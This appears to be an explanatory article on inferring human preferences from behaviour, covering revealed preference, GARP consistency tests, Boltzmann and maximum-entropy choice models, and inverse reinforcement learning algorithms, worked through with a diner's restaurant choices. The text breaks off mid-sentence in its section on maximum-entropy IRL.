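# Inferring human preferences from behaviour and from internal representations

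## What is being inferred, and from what evidence

Preference inference means working out what a person wants from evidence about that person. A preference here is a person's ranking of outcomes, as distinct from what the person does or says. The evidence is usually behaviour, such as the routes a driver takes, the films a subscriber watches or the places where someone eats. In machine learning, the best-known form of preference inference is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which starts from a person's actions and looks for a reward function that would account for them. A reward function is a rule that gives each situation or step a number. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward function, and an algorithm finds by trial and error the behaviour that collects the most reward. More recently, researchers have looked for evidence of preferences inside trained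 neural networks, which may have learned to represent what people want by training on what people write and do.

### Why infer a preference at all

Someone who wants a machine to serve a person's ends could write the reward function by hand or have the machine copy the person, and both are simpler than inferring what the person wants. Writing the reward function is sometimes easy. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of work in economics and machine learning, gives the example of chess, where a win earns 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. It is harder for driving, which *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng) uses as its example of a task with many aims and no obvious formula for trading one off against another.

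Experts also make mistakes on tasks that look easy. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 30 reinforcement learning practitioners to train an agent in a small grid world. The agent's goal is to stay fed, but it can eat only when it is not thirsty, so it must also visit the water. A reward function for this world consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or fed, thirsty or not. 53% of the experts wrote reward functions whose best policy departed significantly from what they intended. For example, if "hungry but not thirsty" scores at least as high as being fed, the agent's best policy is to walk to the water and keep drinking. Booth and colleagues attribute part of the problem to a habit of scoring each state in isolation, even though the algorithm adds up rewards over time. We can't tell from such a simple world how often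 this happens in practice, but the same habit can do more damage in a larger task.

Copying, which researchers call imitation learning, avoids the formula, but it reproduces the person's mistakes and gives little guidance in circumstances the person never faced. In a 2018 experiment that Rawat and Rust describe, a simulated four-legged robot that had learned by imitation failed completely once the experimenters disabled two of its legs. The robot could learn a new, crawling gait when it used a reward function recovered from demonstrations (recorded sequences of situations and actions). Economists similarly estimate preferences to predict behaviour in new circumstances. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily and with little variation, so past sales cannot show what a lower tax would do. Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues estimated buyers' preferences under the existing tax and then computed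 how they would behave under other taxes. In their model, a lower car tax combined with a higher fuel tax left most citizens better off, raised revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions.

Inferring preferences may also allow a machine to do better than the person it learned from. In *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011) observed agents that acted sub-optimally given their own preferences, inferred those preferences, and computed policies that satisfied them significantly better than the demonstrated behaviour did, which a perfect copy of that behaviour could not have done. Google used 110 million trips to fit a reward function for routes in its Maps service, and Rawat and Rust report that the quality of the recommended routes improved by 16 to 24%.

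Finally, some researchers only want to explain behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, mention biologists who use IRL to understand how animals behave. They also point out that how accurate the reward function must be depends on its purpose. For imitation, a reward function that misdescribes the demonstrator's intentions is acceptable if it helps the copying, but when the aim is to learn what someone wants, a wrong reward function is a failure even if it predicts every action.

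### States, actions and values

The formal language comes from the Markov decision process, the standard model of decisions in sequence. It has these parts:

- A state, s, is a situation the person can be in, and an action, a, is something the person can do there.
- The transition probability p(s′|s,a) is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. It depends only on the present state and action, which is what "Markov" means.
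- The reward function r(s,a) gives the number the person collects for taking action a in state s.
- The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that come later. A reward two steps away counts for γ² times its face value.
- A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. It is the full description of what an agent does.

For example, suppose a person is standing at a crossroads. A left turn leads straight to a doughnut shop. A right turn leads into a side street with a vegetarian café at the far end, and the person can turn back from the side street. Suppose also that a meal at the café is worth 10 to this person and a doughnut 8, that walking carries no penalty, and that γ is 0.9.

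To compare the two turns one needs Q(s,a), the value of taking action a in state s and then acting as well as possible:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ · Σ p(s′|s,a) · max Q(s′,a′)

The sum runs over the states s′ that may come next, and the maximum over the actions a′ available in each. The definition is recursive, so it is easiest to compute on a small map by working backwards from the end of the evening.

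| State | Action | Reward | Next | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side street | go on | 10 | café, evening ends | 10 |
| Side street | turn back | 0 | crossroads | 8.1 |
| Crossroads | left | 8 | doughnut shop, evening ends | 8 |
| Crossroads | right | 0 | side street | 9 |

The right turn gives no immediate reward, but its value is 0.9 × 10 = 9, compared with 8 for the left, so the best policy is to turn right. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, warns that papers often use "value" both for an estimate of future reward, as in this table, and for a moral principle, without always saying which they mean.

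The best action can change while the person's tastes stay the same. With γ at 0.7, the right turn is worth only 7, so an impatient person goes left for a doughnut despite liking the café better. If γ stays at 0.9 but the person believes that the café is shut one evening in five, the right turn is worth 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, and the person again goes left. Someone who sees only the left turn therefore can't separate the effects of taste, patience and belief. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), which applies this framework to games, notes that an action's value also shifts with what the player expects the partner to do, even when preferences remain fixed.

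The map also shows why a reward function transfers to new situations better than a copied policy. Suppose the café and the doughnut shop swap places. A machine that has copied "turn right, then go on" now arrives at the doughnuts. A machine that has learned that the café meal is worth 10 and the doughnuts 8 recalculates the values and goes left to the café. The left turn is now worth 10 and the right turn 8.1, because the best course from the side street is to turn back to the café and arrive two steps late. This works only if the rewards are attached to the meals, since rewards attached to the turns would be as useless after the swap as the copied policy.

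### One hundred evenings

Now let this person eat out on 100 evenings, and let an observer count 80 visits to the café and 20 to the doughnut shop. Someone with fixed tastes, correct beliefs and flawless planning would go to the same place all 100 times, unless the two turns happened to be worth exactly the same. So the simple account is missing something, and there are at least four ways to complete it:

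- The person has a mild liking for variety. The café is the favourite, but after several evenings there in a row a doughnut is worth more. All 100 choices then express what the person wants.
- The person has a weak will. They set out for the café every time, and on 20 evenings the smell of doughnuts at the crossroads gets the better of them.
- The person has a false belief about opening hours, and settles for doughnuts on evenings when they wrongly take the café to be shut.
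- The person makes random errors. Most IRL methods start from this assumption, usually in the form of Boltzmann rationality, on which better actions are exponentially more likely.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, gave human judges a similar puzzle. The judges saw a character's path across a grid with a vegetarian café and two branches of a doughnut shop. The character headed for the café but went into a doughnut shop on the way. In one experiment, the judges knew that the character was well informed about the restaurants. The judges had also seen earlier trips that suggested the character liked the café. They rated temptation the most plausible explanation, above a wish for variety. In another experiment, 31 judges saw much the same path without that background and wrote their own explanations. False beliefs and simple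 preferences ranked above temptation. The comparison is loose because the two experiments asked for answers in different forms, but it is consistent with people using whatever else they know about the character to explain the choice.

An observer who looks only at where someone ends up can misjudge their preferences, because actions also depend on beliefs. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) describes an agent that starts within sight of a Chinese restaurant, walks through further rooms until it finds the Japanese restaurant closed, and then heads back towards the Chinese one. This route makes sense only if the agent strongly prefers Japanese food, though its final destination alone would suggest that it prefers Chinese.

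What a digital assistant should do when booking this person's dinners depends on which explanation is right. If the person likes variety, it should book doughnuts about one evening in five. If the person has a weak will, it should book the café and perhaps suggest a route that avoids the crossroads. If the person has a false belief, it only needs to send the correct opening hours, and no booking policy is needed. If the 20 visits were slips, it should book the café every time. The count of 80 and 20 fits all four explanations, but the dates might narrow them down, since doughnuts at regular intervals would suggest variety and doughnuts only on Sundays would suggest a belief about opening hours.

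### Behaviour and internal representations

Behaviour, in the broad sense, includes restaurant visits, clicks, purchases, speech, and answers to questions such as "which of these two do you like better?" In each case, the observer sees outputs and must infer what produced them.

Trained neural networks offer another kind of evidence. As a network processes an input, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, which researchers can record. They can then train a probe, a small classifier or regression, to estimate a quantity from the activations, such as how much people tend to like the meal a sentence describes. A language model trained on many reviews, diaries and complaints may well contain this sort of information, though how much of it researchers can extract depends on their access to the model.

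A probe on a language model gives information about people in general, or about the kind of person the input describes, whereas the 100 evenings give direct evidence about one particular diner. The probe also has a version of the problem that arose with the diner, because a network that predicts doughnut purchases very well may represent what people buy without separately representing what they want.

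### What "preference" can mean

The word "preference" is also ambiguous, and no amount of data can resolve that. It may mean what a person chooses, in which case the person preferred doughnuts on each of the 20 doughnut evenings. It may mean what a person says they want when asked. Or it may mean what they would endorse on reflection, if they knew the café's real hours and had time to think about health, money and pleasure.

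Choices are the easiest to observe, but if preferences are defined as choices, nobody can choose against their preferences. Evans and colleagues describe a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict every time this person smokes and still fail to identify what they value. Lambert traces a related distinction to the economist Amartya Sen, between questions about choice ("what do I want?") and questions about preference ("is X better than Y?").

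Asking people for their opinions helps with the smoker. *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) treats measuring opinions as an important complement to observing behaviour. It also notes that when someone reverses an earlier choice, researchers often attribute the change to noise without asking how the person saw the situation. How a screen displays the options can also influence the answer.

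What a person would endorse on reflection comes closest to what an assistant ought to serve, but nobody can observe it directly. An observer has to infer it from the person's choices and statements, and to do that must assume which of them were mistakes. People also have preferences about their own preferences, as when a smoker wishes they didn't want to smoke. Lambert reports that a minority of economists think this makes preferences prohibitively difficult to measure.

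All three readings assume there is something fairly stable to find, but sometimes there isn't yet. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, describe a viewer who tries a range of films before discovering a taste for thrillers, so the early choices are part of a search. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) goes much further, arguing that people construct their preferences in the situation from memory, social context and identity. It explicitly contrasts this view with IRL. Its main argument is that its theory needs fewer basic assumptions than reward-based theories to reproduce the behaviour they explain. That is a reason to take the theory seriously, but if both theories fit the same behaviour, we can't use that behaviour to choose between them. IRL can answer part of the objection by including the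 context in the state, so that dinner with colleagues and dinner alone count as different situations. This doesn't help if the ranking doesn't exist until the moment of choice.

### From revealed preference to inverse reinforcement learning

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson introduced what became the theory of revealed preference, which infers people's preferences from their choices. Economists of the time explained demand by supposing that consumers maximise utility, but had no reliable way to measure it. Samuelson started from purchases instead. If a shopper can afford bundles a and b and buys a, the shopper has revealed a preference for a over b. Later economists developed tests for whether a whole set of purchases is consistent with a single ranking. Critics objected that tastes change between purchases, and that buying an orange does not show which alternatives the buyer passed over.

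Revealed preference deals mainly with single choices. AIhub's *understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) explains that IRL extends the question to sequences of decisions, where an early step may make sense only in view of a later one, like the right turn into the side street. Economists had already made this extension in the 1980s, calling it dynamic discrete choice, and computer scientists developed it separately. Stuart Russell posed the problem for machine learning in a three-page abstract, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998), partly because humans and animals have no reward function that anyone can look up. Two years later, Andrew Ng and Russell published three algorithms in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Two of them assume that the observer knows the demonstrator's whole policy, and the third works from a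 limited set of recorded paths. Ng and Russell also found that a large set of different reward functions can make the same policy optimal, a problem that researchers have worked on ever since.

Rawat and Rust find that economists and computer scientists have since converged on nearly the same mathematics. Both must assume a behavioural model, a rule that turns a reward function into a policy, because the record of behaviour does not contain one. Samuelson assumes that a shopper buys the best bundle the budget allows, and Ng and Russell assume that a demonstrator acts optimally. Under either rule, a diner with fixed tastes and correct beliefs would split 100 evenings 80 to 20 between two restaurants only if both were worth exactly the same to them.

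## Choosing a model of how preferences lead to actions

Before choosing a behavioural model, an observer can check whether any stable ranking of the options could have produced the choices. If none could, a model that assumes a stable ranking will still return a reward function, but that function may mean little.

### Testing for a consistent ranking

Take a shopper who spends €50 a month on café meals and boxes of doughnuts. Prices change between January and February.

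| Month | Price of a meal | Price of a box | Basket bought | Its cost | Cost of the other month's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | €10 | €5 | 4 meals, 2 boxes | €50 | €40 |
| February | €5 | €10 | 2 meals, 4 boxes | €50 | €40 |

In January the shopper could have bought the February basket and €10 of extra food, but bought the January basket instead. If more food is always better, the January basket must rank strictly higher. In February the January basket would have cost only €40, but the shopper bought the February basket, so no single ranking fits both purchases.

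The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) extends this reasoning to chains of purchases. If a shopper's purchases reveal a preference for basket x over y and for y over z, they also reveal a preference for x over z. The purchases satisfy GARP if, whenever x is revealed preferred to y, directly or through such a chain, the shopper never buys y when x would have cost less. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP exactly when some continuous, increasing utility function fits them all, meaning that it gives each purchased basket at least as much utility as any other basket within the budget. Many different functions may fit the same purchases.

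A set of purchases either satisfies GARP or doesn't, so researchers also measure how badly it fails. The usual measure is the critical cost efficiency index, which runs from 0 to 1. Researchers shrink every budget to the same fraction of its size, then work out which baskets the shopper could have bought but turned down. The index is the largest fraction that leaves no contradictions. The shopper above scores 0.8, because 80% of €50 is just enough to buy the other month's basket.

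In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014) ran a large experiment of this kind with 1,182 Dutch adults. Each person decided 25 times how to divide points between two accounts, at exchange rates that changed from round to round, and the computer then paid out one of the accounts at random. Most participants violated GARP at least once (22.8% never did), but they were much more consistent than simulated people who chose at random, all of whom violated it. The average score was 0.881 for the participants and 0.659 for the simulated people.

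People who choose consistently in one setting may not do so in another. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared the choices of 1,055 customers of a Chinese supermarket chain in a similar task with two years of their meat and vegetable purchases. The average scores were almost identical, at 0.941 in the experiment and 0.946 in the supermarket, but a person's score in one did not predict their score in the other. Chen and colleagues also shuffled each person's spending shares across rounds or months to test whether the real order was more consistent than the shuffled ones. At the 5% significance level, it was for 77% of people in the experiment but only 23% in the supermarket. The high supermarket scores are therefore weak evidence of a stable ranking. These results also count against the conclusion of Choi and colleagues, who found that more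 consistent people had more household wealth and inferred a general ability to make good decisions.

Choices can get a perfect consistency score without being sensible. Choi and colleagues point out that someone who always puts every point into the same account is perfectly consistent, even though both accounts are equally likely to pay out and the chosen one is often the more expensive. People may also follow a simple rule that happens to produce consistent choices, in which case an observer would infer a preference ranking they don't hold.

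The diner's 100 evenings can't fail the test, because at fixed prices they amount to a single basket of 80 café meals and 20 doughnuts, and a contradiction requires at least two baskets. To test this diner, an observer needs to see some evenings with different prices.

### The three standard behavioural models

Choi and colleagues list several reasons why people violate GARP, including slips, shortcuts in hard problems and shifting reference points. Choosing a behavioural model means deciding which of these to allow. According to Skalse and Abate, most IRL algorithms use one of three models.

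Under **optimality**, the person takes only actions with the highest value:

π(a|s) > 0 only if Q\*(s,a) = max Q\*(s,a′)

Here Q\* is the value from the crossroads table, calculated as if the person acts perfectly after the first action. In this model, the person always chooses an action with the highest Q\* and may choose freely between exact ties. The model is simple to use because it has no rationality parameter to set, and each observed action gives an inequality in which the chosen action is worth at least as much as every alternative. The model is reasonable for an expert on an easy task, but a single mistake by the person is enough to rule out the true reward function.

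Under **Boltzmann rationality**, every action has some chance, and better actions are exponentially more likely:

π(a|s) = exp(β · Q\*(s,a)) / Σ exp(β · Q\*(s,a′))

The sum runs over all the actions available in s. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows their choices approach optimality. The model allows any mistake and makes mistakes that lose less value more common, but it allows no other pattern. Two mistakes that lose the same value must be equally likely, even if one is more tempting, and a mistake tonight doesn't change the chance of making it again in the same place tomorrow. If β is positive, the person also can't choose a worse option more often than a better one, so if weak will took someone to the doughnut shop on 60 evenings out of 100, we would infer that they prefer doughnuts.

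Under **maximum causal entropy**, the person maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping their behaviour random:

expected total of γᵗ · [r(s,a) + α · H(π(s))]

H is the entropy of the person's choice in each state, −Σ π(a|s) · log π(a|s), which measures how evenly the probability is spread over the actions. It is 0 when one action is certain and ln 2, about 0.69, when two are equally likely. The weight α sets how much the bonus counts. The best policy under this objective has the same exponential form as Boltzmann rationality, with β = 1/α, but a "soft" value takes the place of Q\*:

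Q_soft(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ · Σ p(s′|s,a) · (1/β) · log Σ exp(β · Q_soft(s′,a′))

This definition of Q differs from the ordinary one only in how it values the next state. It replaces the maximum over next actions with the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, which is always a little higher than the maximum. The gap is largest when several actions are about equally good.

The crossroads map shows the effect. With β at 1 and γ at 0.9, the two models predict:

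| Choice | Boltzmann rationality | Maximum causal entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Crossroads: turn right towards the café | 73% | 77% |
| Side street: go on to the café | 87% | 82% |

A Boltzmann-rational person makes random errors at every step but values each turn as if they will make no more. A maximum-entropy person takes their own later randomness into account when planning and gets a bonus wherever a choice is still open. Under the maximum-entropy model, the value of the right turn rises from 9 to about 9.18 because it leads to a side street with a further choice, while the left turn ends the evening and stays at 8. Turning back from the side street also becomes more attractive, because it returns the person to a junction. The two models are identical if no choices follow.

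Whether real people value open choices in this way is debatable. In *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, Pitis (2026) interprets the bonus as the value of being able to choose rather than having an outcome imposed, and treats whether an artificial agent should have it as a design decision. Skalse and Abate offer a reason that fits people better. A traveller can take a direct train or a slightly faster route with several connections. A perfect planner would take the faster route, but a traveller who knows they might miss a connection may sensibly prefer the direct train. The entropy term roughly captures this, since it penalises plans that work only if every step is exact.

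### What an 80% share implies

The restaurant choice can now be treated as a single decision with nothing after it, so Boltzmann rationality and maximum causal entropy give the same answer. Write u for the utility of each option. Dividing one probability by the other cancels the sum in the denominator:

P(café) / P(doughnuts) = exp(β · (u_café − u_doughnuts)) = 80/20 = 4

Taking logarithms shows that β times the utility difference is ln 4, or about 1.39. The café is therefore worth 1.39 more than the doughnuts if β is 1, but only 0.69 more if β is 2. A careful person with a mild preference and a careless person with a strong one produce the same 80 visits, and observing more evenings would not distinguish them. Pitis notes that choice data identify only the product of β and the scale of the rewards.

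The same problem affects comparisons between people. A second diner who goes to the café on 95 evenings has a product of ln 19, about 2.94. They may like the café about twice as much as the first diner does, or may simply make fewer mistakes. Either way, we can infer which option each diner prefers as long as β is positive, but not how strongly they prefer it.

The product is also only an estimate. With 100 evenings, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 1.9. More evenings would narrow that range but still leave β unknown.

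To separate the two factors, the observer needs some choices for which the rewards are already known. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) calls these known rewards a calibration reward function. Suppose the diner also chooses between €5 and €6 many times and takes the €6 in 95% of cases. If utility is measured in euros, β is then 2.94, and the café is worth 1.39/2.94, or about 47 cents, more than the doughnuts. This works only if the diner is as careful about restaurants as about money. Researchers more often set β to 1 and accept that the resulting utilities have no natural unit.

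### Why the exponential form

Other formulas could also make better options more likely, so the exponential needs a justification. One comes from independence of irrelevant alternatives, the condition that the odds between two options do not depend on what else is available. Suppose also that these odds depend only on the difference in value. With three options, the odds of a over b times the odds of b over c must equal the odds of a over c. So if a difference of 1 gives odds of 3 to 1, a difference of 2 must give 9 to 1, and a difference of 3 must give 27 to 1. Only an exponential function behaves like this. Pitis notes that the argument needs at least three options. For a choice between two, any rising curve satisfies the condition, so the figure of 1.39 for the diner depends partly on a convention.

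*Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals* (Milli, 2022) gives a second justification, based on Herbert Simon's idea that people settle for options that are good enough. The only assumption is that a person's average reward falls short of the best possible by some amount ε. Of all the choice distributions with that shortfall, the Boltzmann distribution has the highest entropy, so it adds the fewest further assumptions. Each ε corresponds to one value of β. If the café is worth 1.39 more than the doughnuts and the diner chooses the doughnuts on a fifth of the evenings, ε is about 0.28. A random chooser would lose 0.69 on average, which corresponds to β = 0. A larger loss would need a negative β, which describes someone who favours the worse option.

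Economists derived the same formula by adding a random term to each option's utility. They usually interpret this term as circumstances that the person knows about but the analyst doesn't, such as a friend's invitation or a craving. On that interpretation, the doughnuts were the better choice on those 20 evenings. The formula fits errors and unseen reasons equally well, so a good fit is not evidence that the 20 visits were mistakes.

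The independence condition is also known to give poor predictions when some options are nearly identical. Suppose the doughnut shop opens an identical branch next door. Most people would expect the diner to keep going to the café about 80 times in 100 and to split the doughnut visits between the branches. Boltzmann rationality instead keeps the odds at 4 to 1 against each branch, so the café's share falls to 67%. The same problem affects inferences from behaviour. If the diner does go to the café 80 times and to each branch 10 times, an observer who lists three options gets odds of 8 to 1 and a product of 2.08 instead of 1.39, although the diner's tastes haven't changed. In an example from Pitis, a language model chooses among 11 equally good answers, ten of which are paraphrases of each other, and the paraphrases together get about 91% of the probability. The standard remedy, the nested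 logit model, groups similar options and models the choice between groups separately from the choice within them.

### Treating other signals as choices

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, show that one formula can cover many kinds of behaviour. The analyst supplies two things. The first is the set C of options that the person was choosing from, which may be implicit. The second is a grounding function ψ, which translates each option into something the robot could do, because the reward function scores the robot's behaviour and can't directly score a push or a button press. The person then chooses as a Boltzmann-rational agent would:

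P(c | r, C) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′)))

| Signal | Options the analyst assumes | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | every path the person could have shown | that path |
| Comparison | the two paths on display | the path picked |
| Correction | every push the person could have given | the robot's path, bent smoothly by the push |
| Switching off | press the button or leave it alone | stopping here, or finishing the planned path |

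Suppose a robot is about to drive across a rug to reach its goal when someone switches it off. The robot can treat this order to stop as a choice, which shows that the person preferred a motionless robot to one that finished its path. Say that stopping is worth 0, reaching the goal is worth 2, and the robot considers two possibilities equally likely: the person doesn't mind the rug being crossed, or crossing it subtracts 5. With β at 1, the probability that the person presses the off button is 12% if they don't mind and 95% if they do. By Bayes' rule, one press raises the probability that the person minds from 50% to 89%. With β at 0.2, the same press raises it only to 62%, because a person who doesn't mind is more likely to press the button anyway.

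Now suppose that the person pushes the robot to one side. The robot works out the smooth path that starts and ends where the old one did and passes through the point it was pushed to. It then compares this path with the ones that other pushes would have produced:

| Push | Total steps | Steps on the rug |
|---|---|---|
| none | 10 | 4 |
| small | 11 | 1 |
| large | 14 | 0 |

Suppose each step has a penalty of 1 and each step on the rug has a further penalty of w. If the person never makes mistakes and gives the small push, w must be between 1/3 and 3. With a lower w they would have left the robot alone, and with a higher w they would have pushed harder. Under Boltzmann rationality, values outside this range become less likely but remain possible. The push gives no information about how much the person cares about the goal, because all three paths end there.

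The scheme's main benefit is that it lets the analyst combine different signals. If the signals are conditionally independent given the reward function, the analyst multiplies their probabilities, using a separate β for each type of signal. The scheme also improves how a robot interprets language. Standing still would satisfy the instruction "Do not go into the water", but the robot can infer that the speaker probably wants something else, because someone who wanted it to stand still would have said so.

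This approach requires an extra assumption about which options the person had in mind. Observation rarely shows those options, and a wrong guess can distort the inferred reward. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with a wrong model of the person may end up with a worse reward function than a designer would have written by hand.

### How well noisy rationality fits people

Direct tests of β are small. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) describes a study in which seven people gave demonstrations and comparisons in a grid world. The researchers estimated each person's β from four reward functions and used it to infer a fifth. For demonstrations, this worked better than setting β to 1. For comparisons it mattered less, because people were already close to optimal. The researchers deliberately made the controls for the demonstrations slippery,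 so the study can't show that demonstrations are noisier in general, but it does suggest that β depends on the task as well as the person. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) reports that standard methods for learning from human feedback still use one fixed β for everything.

Errors that follow a pattern are the greater difficulty. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022) observe in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* that models of noisy optimality can predict behaviour in new environments from little data when people are nearly optimal, but fail when people are systematically suboptimal. Their alternative applies the noise to whole policies. It assumes that a person draws a policy once and sticks to it, so someone who has made a mistake in one place will probably make it there again, and the model can learn this from observed behaviour. It predicted people's behaviour as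 well as imitation learning did, with far less data. Models of particular biases also specify what the mistake is.

Experiments on belief give some idea of how common systematic errors are. *Who is More Bayesian* (2025) re-analyses studies in which people judged which of two containers a sample had come from. In one experiment, 77% of people gave answers that looked like correct reasoning plus random noise, compared with 32% in another and none in a third, which was run online. In the online experiment, 62% gave too much weight to what they knew beforehand and the other 38% to the sample. Such errors about facts can also affect choices, and random noise does not describe errors that consistently lean in one direction.

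It is often unclear whether a model that fits people's choices better is also a better guide to what they want. In *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* (2026), 167 people chose among five ponchos. A model in which people draw up a shortlist and then pick from it fitted the choices of 93 of them almost perfectly. Yet ordinary utility maximisation, which fitted only approximately, narrowed down most participants' preferences more than any perfectly fitting rival did. According to the paper, there is little hope of a general answer to whether such people maximise utility with some noise or follow a simpler rule exactly.

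## Recovering a reward function from demonstrations

Once an observer has chosen a behavioural model, they can look for a reward function that would have produced the recorded behaviour. Most IRL algorithms start with a candidate reward function, then repeatedly work out how a person with that reward function would behave, compare this with the demonstrations and adjust the function. They differ mainly in how they make the comparison and in what they do when several reward functions fit.

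A map with three routes is enough to compare them. Suppose that two routes lead to the café, one of them much longer, and that the diner's 100 evenings divide like this:

| Route | Café meals | Blocks walked | Evenings |
|---|---|---|---|
| to the doughnut shop | 0 | 1 | 20 |
| to the café by the main road | 1 | 2 | 60 |
| to the café through the park | 1 | 4 | 20 |

Café meals and blocks walked are features, meaning measurable properties of a route that the person may care about. The early algorithms usually treat the reward as a weighted sum of features:

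reward of a route = w_meal · (café meals) + w_walk · (blocks walked)

A doughnut has a reward of 0, so w_meal is how much more reward a café meal gives than a doughnut. We leave out discounting to keep the arithmetic short. On an average evening, the diner eats 0.8 café meals and walks 2.2 blocks.

### Ng and Russell's linear programme

The basic method in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* takes the person's complete policy and the transition probabilities as given, and assumes that the policy is optimal. Each action that the person could have taken but didn't then yields an inequality, which Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives from the definition of an optimal policy:

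Σ p(s′|s,π(s)) · V(s′) ≥ Σ p(s′|s,a) · V(s′)

Here π(s) is the action the person takes in state s, a is any alternative, and V(s′) is the value of arriving in s′ and following the person's policy from there. In this version, the reward depends only on the state, so the reward for being in s is the same on both sides and cancels. The observer knows the policy, so they can work out how often and how soon it leads to each state. V is then a sum of the unknown rewards with known weights, and a standard technique called linear programming can find rewards that satisfy all the inequalities together.

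A reward of 0 everywhere satisfies every inequality, and so do many other reward functions. Ng and Russell therefore pick the one under which the person's actions beat the alternatives by the largest total margin. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) list two additions to this method: a cap on each reward, which stops the margin from growing without limit, and a penalty on the total size of the rewards, which favours solutions in which most of them are 0.

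If the diner had taken the main road every evening, the inequalities would imply that walking is not a pleasure, since otherwise the park would be better, and that the café is worth at least one block of walking, since otherwise the doughnut shop would be better. But the diner used all three routes. A perfect planner does that only if the routes are exactly tied, which requires w_meal = 0 and w_walk = 0.

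### Matching feature counts

In 2004, Abbeel and Ng set an easier target. Their algorithm aims to perform as well as the demonstrator, who need not be optimal, without necessarily finding the right reward function. It relies on a policy's feature expectations, the discounted total of each feature that the policy collects on average:

μ(π) = expected total of γᵗ · φ(sₜ)

Here φ(sₜ) is the list of feature values at step t. The value of a policy is just w · μ(π), so two policies with the same feature expectations are equally good whatever the weights are. A machine that averages 0.8 café meals and 2.2 blocks an evening serves the diner as well as the diner does, even if it has the weights wrong. The algorithm works towards such a match as follows:

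1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights under which the person beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. If that margin is no more than a chosen tolerance ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, add it to the list and go back to step 2.

At the end, a designer can pick an acceptable policy from the list, or the machine can choose among them at random with suitable probabilities. Abbeel and Ng prove that the loop ends after a limited number of rounds and calculate how many demonstrations are enough. With two features, γ at 0.9 and a tolerance of one tenth of the highest possible value, their formula gives about 1,750 demonstrations for 95% confidence. This is a worst-case guarantee, so fewer may be enough in practice. Their simpler projection version replaces the optimisation in step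 2 with a short geometric calculation, and it converged slightly faster in their grid-world tests.

The diner's map shows why this method is better for imitating someone than for learning what they want. Only one mixture of the three routes matches the diner's averages exactly, and it uses the park on 20% of evenings. The park is the best route only for someone who enjoys walking, and the main road is best only for someone who doesn't. To copy this diner, the machine therefore has to alternate between policies for people with opposite tastes.

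### Bayesian IRL

An observer can also keep all the candidate reward functions and work out how probable each one is. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), start with a prior, P(r), which describes how plausible each reward function is before any observation. They assume that the person is Boltzmann-rational and update the prior by Bayes' rule:

P(r | demonstrations) ∝ P(r) · Π π(aᵢ|sᵢ; r)

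The product runs over all the observed actions. The prior lets the observer express what they already know. A prior concentrated near 0 suits problems in which most states don't matter, and one with peaks at both ends of the scale suits problems with a few goals. For an adventure game, Ramachandran and Amir used a prior that links the rewards of neighbouring states, because once the player has the treasure, it makes no difference whether a door is locked.

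There are far too many reward functions to score one by one, so the algorithm, PolicyWalk, takes a random walk among them:

1. Choose a random reward function from a fine grid and compute its optimal policy.
2. Propose a neighbouring reward function on the grid.
3. Check whether the old policy is still optimal. If it isn't, update it, which is usually quick because little has changed.
4. Move to the new reward function if it is more probable than the old one. If it is less probable, move with a probability equal to the ratio of the two.

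In the long run, the walk visits each reward function in proportion to its probability, so the output is a large sample that shows which reward functions are probable and how uncertain the answer is. A machine that has to act can plan for the average reward function instead of for each one in the sample, because Ramachandran and Amir prove that the best policy for the average has the smallest expected loss.

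They also prove that, if the person's policy is optimal and the observer knows all of it, Ng and Russell's method returns the most probable reward function under a prior concentrated near 0. The method's penalty on large rewards is therefore an assumption about what people want. In simulations with 10 to 1,000 states, the Bayesian method's estimates were substantially closer than Ng and Russell's to the true rewards of two imperfect agents, one that had not finished learning and one that planned only a limited number of steps ahead. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents a sampler that does simpler calculations at each step than PolicyWalk, scales better and also handles continuous states.

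### Maximum-entropy IRL

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, kept the idea of matching feature counts but looked for a single probability distribution over whole routes. On larger maps, many distributions match the demonstrator's averages. Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy, because it favours no route more than the averages require. It has a familiar form:

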